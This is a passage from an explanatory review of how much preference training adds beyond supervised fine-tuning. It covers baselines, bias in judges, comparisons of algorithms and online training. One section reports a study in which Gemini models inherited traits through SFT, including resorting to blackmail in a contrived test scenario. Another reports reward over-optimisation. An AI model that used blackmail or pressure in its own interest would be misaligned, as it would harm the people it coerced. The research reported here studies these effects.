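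This is the best evidence that preference pairs can be worth including in a fair comparison, though two of the four tests favour them. In the summarisation test, the SFT model was trained on summaries written by Reddit users and scored by how often it beat summaries of the same kind. A perfect imitator would win about half the time, however many demonstrations it had, while training on preference pairs doesn't have this limit. IFEval and GSM8K don't have this problem because a program can check the answers, and in maths even the best split gave only a modest improvement over SFT alone.

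The recommended split also differs greatly from current practice. Preference pairs made up only about 8% of the combined SFT and preference data for Olmo 3 Think. This doesn't make either choice wrong, because Raghavendra and colleagues tested no more than 20,000 examples for a single skill and only models below 10 billion parameters, while a general assistant needs demonstrations of many skills. Their results do suggest that, within a single skill, the benefit of more SFT data falls early, and that preference pairs become worth adding at that point.

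### SFT on a preference-trained model's answers

The example answers used to train SFT baselines often come from preference-trained models, as they did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Even an "SFT only" model may therefore owe some of its quality to preferences that someone else collected.

The mathematics of preference optimisation explains how this can happen. For a given reward r, the ideal model after preference training is

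π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the teacher's reference model gave two answers equal probability, the better answer has a reward one point higher, and β is 0.5. After ideal preference training, the odds of the better answer are e² to 1, or about 88% against 12%. A student that trains on a large sample of the teacher's answers will see the better one 88% of the time, and its SFT loss is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of 88% too. It has learned the teacher's preference without seeing a preference pair. If the student then goes through DPO with similar preferences, there is less left for it to learn.

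*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the source of the SFT answers matters. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with answers written by GPT-3.5. One group of models was trained with SFT on the GPT-3.5 answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on the other 90%, where GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. This usually beat SFT on GPT-3.5 answers to all the prompts, sometimes by more than 10 points of win rate.

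The researchers then dropped the preference stage and trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. These SFT models matched or beat the preference-trained ones for every base model. When the preference-trained models also started from GPT-4's answers, DPO with GPT-4's labels added little or nothing. The same pattern appeared when Claude both wrote the answers and labelled the preferences.

This result is striking because the test favoured preference training, since the model that labelled the pairs also judged the final answers, with the same instructions. But a GPT-4 answer gives the student hundreds of tokens to learn from, while a GPT-4 label indicates only which of two weaker answers is better. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around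 the 40th. Training on comparisons among its own answers improved the student, but it still did worse than a student that copied the teacher, because almost none of the answers being compared were very good. The simulation exaggerates the problem a little, since each real pair included one answer from the teacher used for SFT.

The measured gain from preference training can be misleading, depending on which model writes the demonstrations. If GPT-3.5 writes them and GPT-4 supplies the labels, the gain includes the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and better demonstrations would have produced much of the same improvement. If GPT-4 writes the demonstrations, DPO appears to add almost nothing, but GPT-4's answers are good partly because of its own preference training. The student's small gain is therefore weak evidence of how much preferences contributed across the training of both models.

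Datasets with answers from models of the GPT-3.5 family are common. Sharma and colleagues list Alpaca, Self-Instruct and UltraChat as examples, and the answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, also come largely from GPT-3.5. Training on a teacher model's answers could pass on its opinions as well as its skill.

The findings do not show that preference training is unnecessary in general. A developer building the most capable models has no better model to copy, and human demonstrations can be a poor substitute, as the Reddit summaries were for Stiennon and colleagues.

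### Can developers filter out inherited behaviour?

Deleting examples that display an inherited trait often fails to produce a cleaner SFT baseline. In a 2026 post, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team investigated why. The team studied three traits, which it calls "hereditary", that Gemini had after SFT alone and comparison models lacked: Gemini expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

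The post lists seven hypotheses, and its experiments bear on all of them, at least for the second and third traits:

| Hypothesis | Why filtering might fail | Result for date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still open |
| 2. Subliminal learning | Unrelated text passes on traits when teacher and student share an initialisation | Evidence against |
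| 3a. Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Evidence against a simple version |
| 3b. Persona from post-training | The remaining answers still imply an assistant with the trait | Still open |
| 4a. Underspecification | The SFT prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Evidence against |
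| 4b. Bad prompts | Some prompts cause odd generalisation, however good the answers | Evidence against |
| 5. Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Evidence against |

In the main experiment, the team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from other companies' models. Since the prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both runs, neither could be the main cause, which counts against hypotheses 4a, 4b and 5.

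Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations. Negative emotion, unlike the other two traits, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher. If SFT simply switched on a single Gemini persona, all three traits should have moved together.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced date confusion, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

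A researcher who wants an SFT baseline without a teacher's habits may have to replace the teacher, because removing suspicious examples leaves others that can teach the same habits. The post is evidence about how traits pass through SFT answers, but it doesn't trace date confusion or blackmail to preference training.

A model trained on another model's outputs also inherits only part of that model's behaviour. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models on 23 aspects of how they carry out everyday tasks, such as when they ask the user a question. Fine-tuning a model on another model's work, with either SFT or DPO, changed some of this behaviour but left much of it intact. A model trained on GPT-3.5's outputs probably inherits some of the effects of GPT-3.5's preference training, but no one has published a measure of how much.

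### How much of the gain is length?

The benchmark can distort the measured gain as much as the baseline can. The best-studied distortion comes from answer length. People and language models both tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to score them higher, and training against those scores produces longer answers. If the final judge has the same preference, the model appears to improve at every step.

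Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect of answer length in 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by users' votes; and RLCD, with synthetic conversations. They grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. In a second experiment, they discarded the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length.

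| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, before → after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training with a reward based only on length reproduced almost the whole gain over SFT. But the last row shows that on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers hardly helped, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-only training. Training for length evidently changed something else too, so the judges may not have been simply rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive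 answers. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

Preference training can also help without adding length. When the researchers balanced the Stack pairs so that longer answers were no more likely to win, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than after SFT. A judge preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. Balancing did not work as well on the other two datasets.

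AlpacaEval's designers responded to this problem with a statistical correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model. In simplified form, it is

P(model wins) = σ( model quality + length effect + question difficulty )

where the length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline model's. The effect levels off for large differences, since a judge that likes a 600-word answer may not care much about another 200 words. To get the length-controlled score, the researchers set the length effect to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 questions. If a model's entire advantage is a length effect of 0.5, for example, its ordinary win rate is about 62% and its corrected one is 50%.

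Correcting win rates for answer length removes most of the effect of verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had been through preference training, which suggests that verbosity had inflated some of their earlier results.

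Length-controlled scores are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's score moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested, asking for more detail raised the length-controlled score by at most 5 points over the normal prompt. Most of the Olmo, OLMo and Tülu chat models gained 17 to 28 points, which is therefore too much for the remaining length bias to explain alone. Length bias is harder to rule out for the 6.7 points that Olmo 3 Think 7B gained, although Olmo 3's judge was a different model and may react differently to length.

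Correcting for length can also remove a real improvement, because a longer answer may contain an example or a warning that the user needed. The regression estimates the judge's preference if lengths were equal, without distinguishing useful length from padding.

### Do judges reward style over substance?

Length is only one feature of style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score better with a judge also know more, follow instructions better or are safer. Their main judged benchmark was Arena-Hard, and most of their models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training.

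They first asked judges to give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between each criterion and the overall score was:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures can't show that style caused the verdicts, because the same judge gave all the scores and its overall score for an answer may have influenced its style score. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers altered the answers directly. They made four versions of the best-scoring model's answers, each with a different change. Making the answers repetitive lowered the score by 8%, and adding one important factual error to each answer lowered it by 13%. Compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making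 them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

The changes differed in size, since sarcasm affected a whole answer and the factual error only one claim. Even so, a 13% loss probably greatly understates how much a user who relied on the answers would mind a serious mistake in every one.

To measure substance directly, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known correct answers into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions. They then compared three SFT models with the same models after DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset:

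| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose for all three models, and more than doubled for two of them, but world knowledge fell in each case. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, and only the Magpie model became much safer. A researcher who used only Arena-Hard would have reported clear success for all three models.

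Feuer and colleagues conclude that SFT has the larger effect on alignment, and that the amount of data and the variety of prompts best predict results. In their table, the choice of SFT data changed instruction following by 7.2 points and safety by 6.7 before any DPO, while DPO changed instruction following by no more than 2 points. Variety mattered even for specialised skills. A model trained on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath scored 3.3 on their maths tests, compared with 10.7 for one trained on Bagel, a general mixture of 4 million examples. Specialised data was not always a handicap, however, as a model trained on another maths dataset, Numina-CoT, scored 13.0.

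The conclusion about stages is weaker than the one about judges. Gains were easier to achieve with SFT, because it started from a model that could barely act as an assistant. SFT also used between 200,000 and 450,000 examples, while DPO used about 60,000 pairs from one dataset. Other preference methods, especially ORPO, did better than DPO in the same setting, though none improved on the SFT baseline in every respect. DPO does not always cause a loss of knowledge, since the Tülu 3 models' MMLU scores rose after it. Feuer and colleagues' results show that a big gain on a judged test can accompany almost no gain elsewhere, but not that this is typical.

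### Have newer judges lost these biases?

Some biases have faded, but most of the judges in one recent test still strongly favoured markdown. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. In a small human comparison, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

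The same judges disagreed about length. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred an expanded version of an answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version.

By autumn 2026, judges' bias towards padding seems to have reversed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the better of two answers was padded, all five turned against it more often than chance would explain, despite instructions to ignore length. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. The order of the answers also had little effect on the newer judges' choices.

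The newest judges remained sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful often made it lose, and this weakness was at least as large as in the judges of 2024. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so the judges could have been right to mark some of them down. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so their results don't show whether the newest judges still favour it.

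Even a less biased judge can make a test unfair if it also helped to train the model. GPT-4.1 ranked some of the training answers for Olmo 3 Instruct and also judged its chat test, so part of the model's large gain on that test may come from matching GPT-4.1's particular preferences. The Think models' preference pairs did not depend on GPT-4.1's rankings, and those models gained much less on the same test. But the Instruct and Think models differ in other ways too, so GPT-4.1's double role may not explain all of the difference.

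### Which flaws exaggerate the gain, and which hide it?

| Flaw | Effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|
| Comparing only with the starting checkpoint | Exaggerates it when more SFT on good answers would also have helped |
| SFT answers from a weaker model than the one supplying preference labels | Exaggerates it |
| A judge that favours markdown or a particular tone | Exaggerates it if the preference pairs teach that style |
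| The same model labelling the pairs and judging the test | Exaggerates it |
| SFT answers from a preference-trained model | Hides what earlier preference training contributed |
| Correcting for length when the extra length is useful | Hides it |
| A judge that favours long answers | Exaggerates it if training adds length, and hides it if training makes answers shorter |

The flaws that exaggerate the gain mostly affect measures of chat quality, where the reported gains are also largest. The true improvement in chat quality is probably smaller than reported, but no study has removed all the biases at once, so a corrected figure would be a guess. A judge's taste in style has less effect on maths and TruthfulQA scores. Both Olmo 3 Instruct models gained more than 12 points on MATH, which is hard to attribute to formatting or tone, although extra SFT might have produced some of the gain.

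Inherited preference training affects every kind of test by an unknown amount. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a small gain after SFT as evidence that human or AI preferences contribute little to how models behave. It matters little to a developer deciding whether to run DPO on a given checkpoint, who only needs to know whether DPO improves that checkpoint.

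## Do newer algorithms or online training add more?

The gains measured for the Olmo, OLMo and Tülu models came from DPO on fixed sets of preference pairs, so the method could be the reason some of them were small. Developers can instead use one of the many variants of DPO's loss, or train online, on answers the model writes as it learns. New losses have rarely beaten well-tuned DPO by much. Online training has produced much larger gains on chat tests, but it depends on a good reward model.

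### Many algorithms in one code base

Researchers who introduce an algorithm usually test it with their own models, data and code, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement the algorithm caused. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one code base and compared some of them in about 240 training runs. The models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All training used problems from GSM8K, the test of grade-school maths. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of solutions the models had generated.

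Every method started from the same Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions. The scores below therefore compare SFT and preference optimisation as alternatives, and don't measure what preference optimisation adds after SFT.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
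| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5B and 3B parameters, SFT beat every offline preference method and SimPO came last. At 7B the order reversed, with SimPO first and SFT barely improving on the starting model.

The online method, a version of GRPO, had the best score at 1.5B. It apparently learned from whether its solutions were correct, which would make it RLVR rather than preference optimisation. At 0.5B it did slightly worse than SFT, perhaps because such a small model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Li did not run it on the larger models, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its lead there.

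### Did any variant beat DPO?

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each with different random seeds. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. The p-value for this 4.1-point lead was 0.013, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a study that compared only ORPO with DPO would have reported a significant improvement.

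Even if all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO, each would have about a 5% chance of passing a 5% threshold. If the tests were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.26%. ORPO's 1.3% is well above that, so its lead is not statistically significant. Only SimPO passed the stricter threshold, and it was 11.5 points worse than DPO.

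Failing the test doesn't mean the variants are equal to DPO. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across only five runs, so a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. Li states that the design could reliably detect differences of 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a 4.1-point lead didn't pass.

A bug in the repeated runs also made the software feed in the training data in the same order whatever the seed, and 12 of the 20 methods finished all five runs with exactly the same loss. Runs like these are not independent, so the p-values are less reliable than they look. After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5B model three times each with SFT and four preference methods, and the table above uses those scores. IPO's three runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO's between 48.2% and 49.6%. The choice of loss function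 may well change scores by a few points on this test, although Li puts its typical effect at about 1 point.

SimPO's settings may partly explain its poor results. Li used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but DPO multiplies β by a log-ratio for the whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. To reach Li's target margin of 0.5, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 5. This makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average, an extreme target for two solutions to the same problem. The settings can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO did well with them at 7B.

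### How much of the reversal was formatting?

The main scores count an answer only if it appears in exactly the required format. Li also reports a more lenient score, which counts answers that can be extracted from other formats. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% on the strict score and 62.9% on the lenient one, so the 3B results mostly reflect formatting. In the original 3B runs, SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the lenient score to between 40% and 45%.

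At 7B, the choice of measure decides which method wins:

| Training | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

On the lenient measure, SimPO falls from first place to fourth, less than a point above SFT, while DPO still leads SFT by 4.7 points. The preference methods' advantage over SFT at 7B therefore looks real but smaller than it first appeared. SimPO's rise from worst to best was largely due to format.

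The 7B runs also differed from the others in using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to them. To check whether this could explain the reversal, Li trained the 3B model with and without adapters. SFT and SimPO scored almost the same either way, and DPO's difference of 1.6 points was within its variation between runs. This is some evidence that model size caused the reversal, but the 3B scores depended mostly on formatting, and there were no 7B runs without adapters to confirm it.

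None of these results measure alignment, and the differences between methods nearly disappear on other maths problems. For models with 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, which has harder problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports a still smaller experiment, in which DPO raised GPT-2's accuracy at spotting paraphrased questions from 89.87% to 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run. The rejected answer in every pair was the wrong label, so the pairs contained no information beyond what was already in the SFT data.

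### Do variants help with chat?

The best case for a new loss comes from chat tests, where Meng and colleagues reported large improvements with SimPO. SimPO also corrects for answer length, which addresses a known weakness of DPO.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared the losses under more controlled conditions. They started from Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that had been through SFT but no preference training. A very large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, played the part of the human whose preferences the models should learn. It scored several of the SFT model's answers to each of 120,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer the rejected one. The same reward model then judged the finished models, and the researchers tuned the settings of each method separately. These are the win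 rates over the SFT model on the AlpacaEval prompts:

| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| KTO | 62.8% | 68.2% |

At 8B, DPO and SimPO were level. At 70B, DPO led by 5 points, but each 70B figure comes from one run, and the lead was only 2 points on a second set of prompts. KTO was clearly worse at both sizes. A poor choice of loss can evidently remove much of the gain, but none of the offline losses that Sun and colleagues tried was much better than DPO.

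These win rates are not corrected for length, which could hide an advantage of SimPO. DPO may also have done better here than in other comparisons because the researchers tuned it as carefully as the other two methods. All three methods beat SFT comfortably, although using the same judge for training and testing probably inflates their win rates.

### Safety differs more between algorithms

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms on several measures. They trained the original LLaMA-7B with SFT on general instructions, then applied PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO with a mixture of general and safety preferences. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and 98% of its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators.

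The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the model produced a harmful answer, first on prompts from the same source as the safety training data and then on two unfamiliar sets:

| Training | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| SFT, then PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
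| SFT, then ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The SFT model was not trained on the safety data, so much of the fall from 91.4% to 2.6% with DPO could have come from that data. SFT on the safe answers might have achieved some of it. Comparing the four preference methods with one another is fairer, since they all used the same data. They were within 6 points of one another on familiar prompts but almost 50 points apart on DataAdvisor, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed most of the difference.

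ORPO's result hints that imitating the chosen answers alone might also have generalised poorly. ORPO's loss includes an SFT term on those answers, yet training with it still led to harmful responses to half of the DataAdvisor prompts. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term may explain why ORPO generalised so poorly.

PPO also did more than pick out good answers that the SFT model was already giving. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest, 88.1% of the answers kept for DataAdvisor were still harmful.

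At the same low sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), models trained with every method refused fewer than 3% of ordinary requests, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything. These requests were mostly plain instructions, however, so the result is only limited evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Differences on the other measures were smaller. The judge rated between 76% and 80% of each model's answers to familiar instructions as at least as factual as a reference answer. A combined diversity score at the higher temperature ranged from 0.46 to 0.49, with SFT in the middle. DPO and KTO made answers wordier. The judge rated 49% of DPO's answers as at least as concise as the reference, compared with 66% for SFT and 64% for PPO.

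### How much does online training add?

After enough offline DPO, the model's answers may no longer resemble those in its fixed pairs, and further training on those pairs may do little to correct its current mistakes. Online DPO replaces them with new pairs during training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a pair.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured what this adds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, using an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to rank the answers. Even their offline pairs consisted of the starting model's own answers, ranked by the same reward model. The main difference was how often the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights:

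| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO roughly doubled the gain from offline DPO on both tests. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less, and each scored higher on one test. Occasional refreshes are useful in practice because the developer can generate many answers in parallel between them. These refreshes recovered most of the benefit, though on Arena-Hard refreshing every 10 steps was clearly worse than refreshing every step.

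The 8-billion-parameter model's 83% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is somewhat suspect, because the judge for that figure was itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The trained models' answers also grew longer, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. On 500 problems from MATH, the same training lowered the model's score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together, with automatic checks providing the reward for maths, avoided this loss and reached 57.3%.

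On chat, online DPO scored 30 points above offline DPO, far more than the length bias left in length-controlled scores is likely to explain. If answers generated during training would have helped the Olmo, OLMo and Tülu models in the same way, their measured gains are smaller than what preference optimisation could have added on chat tests.

### Why online and offline training should match in theory

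Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a fixed set of human preferences, then uses it to rank new answers that no human has looked at. The new labels contain no information about human preferences that wasn't already in the original pairs or the models, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under ideal conditions they would not. The argument builds on the link between rewards and models that DPO exploits:

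1. Online training first fits a reward r to the preference pairs by minimising the reward-model loss.
2. It then finds the model that best balances r against the KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, β times that model's log-ratio equals r, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.
3. DPO puts this log-ratio into the same loss and fits it to the same pairs. It therefore arrives at the same reward, and so at the same model.

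A separate reward model and DPO's log-ratio are two ways of writing down a reward, just as probability and odds are two ways of writing down how likely a coin is to land heads. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100, we could estimate the probability of heads as 0.6 or the odds as 1.5 to 1. These estimates describe the same coin because the best fit to the data doesn't depend on which form we use.

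The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, and that the network can represent the ideal model. Swamy and colleagues came as close to these conditions as they could in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Their reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the language model, with one extra layer, and was trained on the same preference pairs. They used DPO with the same settings for both offline and online training. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model picked the best and worst.

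Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. Online DPO also improved models already trained with offline DPO on the same pairs.

### Judging an answer can be easier than writing one

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap and found evidence against most of them:

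- Online training might stay closer to the reference model, but both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- Extra samples might make the optimum easier to find, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the pairs came from a single SFT model.
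- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

Their preferred explanation is a gap between generation and verification. In a maze, one of their examples, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a good rule for judging summaries may be simple, while writing a good summary requires a sensible choice at every token.

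A reward model can learn a simple rule for scoring responses from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains a model to score well under that rule, which takes computation but no more human data. DPO has no separate reward model and expresses the preference through token probabilities, so it has to learn the harder task of generating good responses directly from the pairs. Both approaches could represent the same solution, but online training is more likely to find it with the data available.

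If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would need to know that human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although the models could still learn more, since further offline training helped slightly.

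These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But the tasks are unusual, and changing the reward or the length of the summary changes more than the difficulty of judging. All the experiments used one family of fairly small models and one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

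### Is it the fresh answers or the separate judge?

Online training usually adds two things to DPO, new answers and a separate reward model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate their effects by studying iterative DPO, which generates a new batch of answers a few times during training. With models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, it beat offline DPO even though both started from the same preference data. A separate reward model also judged new answers more accurately than the one implied by DPO's log-ratios.

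Zhang and colleagues then used the separate reward model in offline training, without generating any new answers. An ordinary preference label records only that answer A beat answer B. They added the reward model's estimate of how likely A was to win, so that training could distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. The result suggests that a good part of the online advantage comes from the reward model, which fits Swamy and colleagues' account. But the method can also use other language models to build the reward model, so some of its improvement may come from what those models had already learned.

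Online training can also go badly wrong if the judge is poor. Sun and colleagues compared offline and online training with the same loss, a relative of DPO that takes account of how much better one answer scored than another. They ran the online version twice, once with the true judge providing the scores and once with a reward model that had learned from the preference pairs. These are the win rates over SFT on the AlpacaEval prompts:

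| Answers | Source of the scores | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | True judge | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Fresh | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Fresh | Learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

With the true judge, fresh answers added about 5 points. Repeating the process helped further, and after three rounds the 70B model beat the SFT model 93.8% of the time. Offline training also improved, and its disadvantage shrank, when the researchers built new pairs from the latest model before each round.

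With the learned reward model, the 70B model was barely better than after SFT. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, which is over-optimisation. This conflicts with the result on Reddit summaries, where online training with a reward model learned from the same pairs beat offline DPO. Chat covers a much wider range of requests than summarisation, so a simple rule for judging may be harder to learn. The training also differed, and no experiment has yet shown which difference was responsible. A developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons can't assume that online training will beat DPO, and should check the reward model against fresh human judgements before relying on it.

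## Which stage sets a model's values and safety behaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning usually has the largest effect on the opinions a model expresses, and preference training on ordinary data changes them less. This seems to be mainly because the two answers in a typical preference pair take much the same position, so training on them can improve how a model writes but does little to change its opinions. When researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite positions, DPO changed models' stances greatly.

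The evidence on safety is more mixed. Google DeepMind found that Gemini models trained with SFT alone behaved much like the finished versions, but Olmo 3.1 Think became far safer during reinforcement learning.

### How quickly SFT changes expressed values

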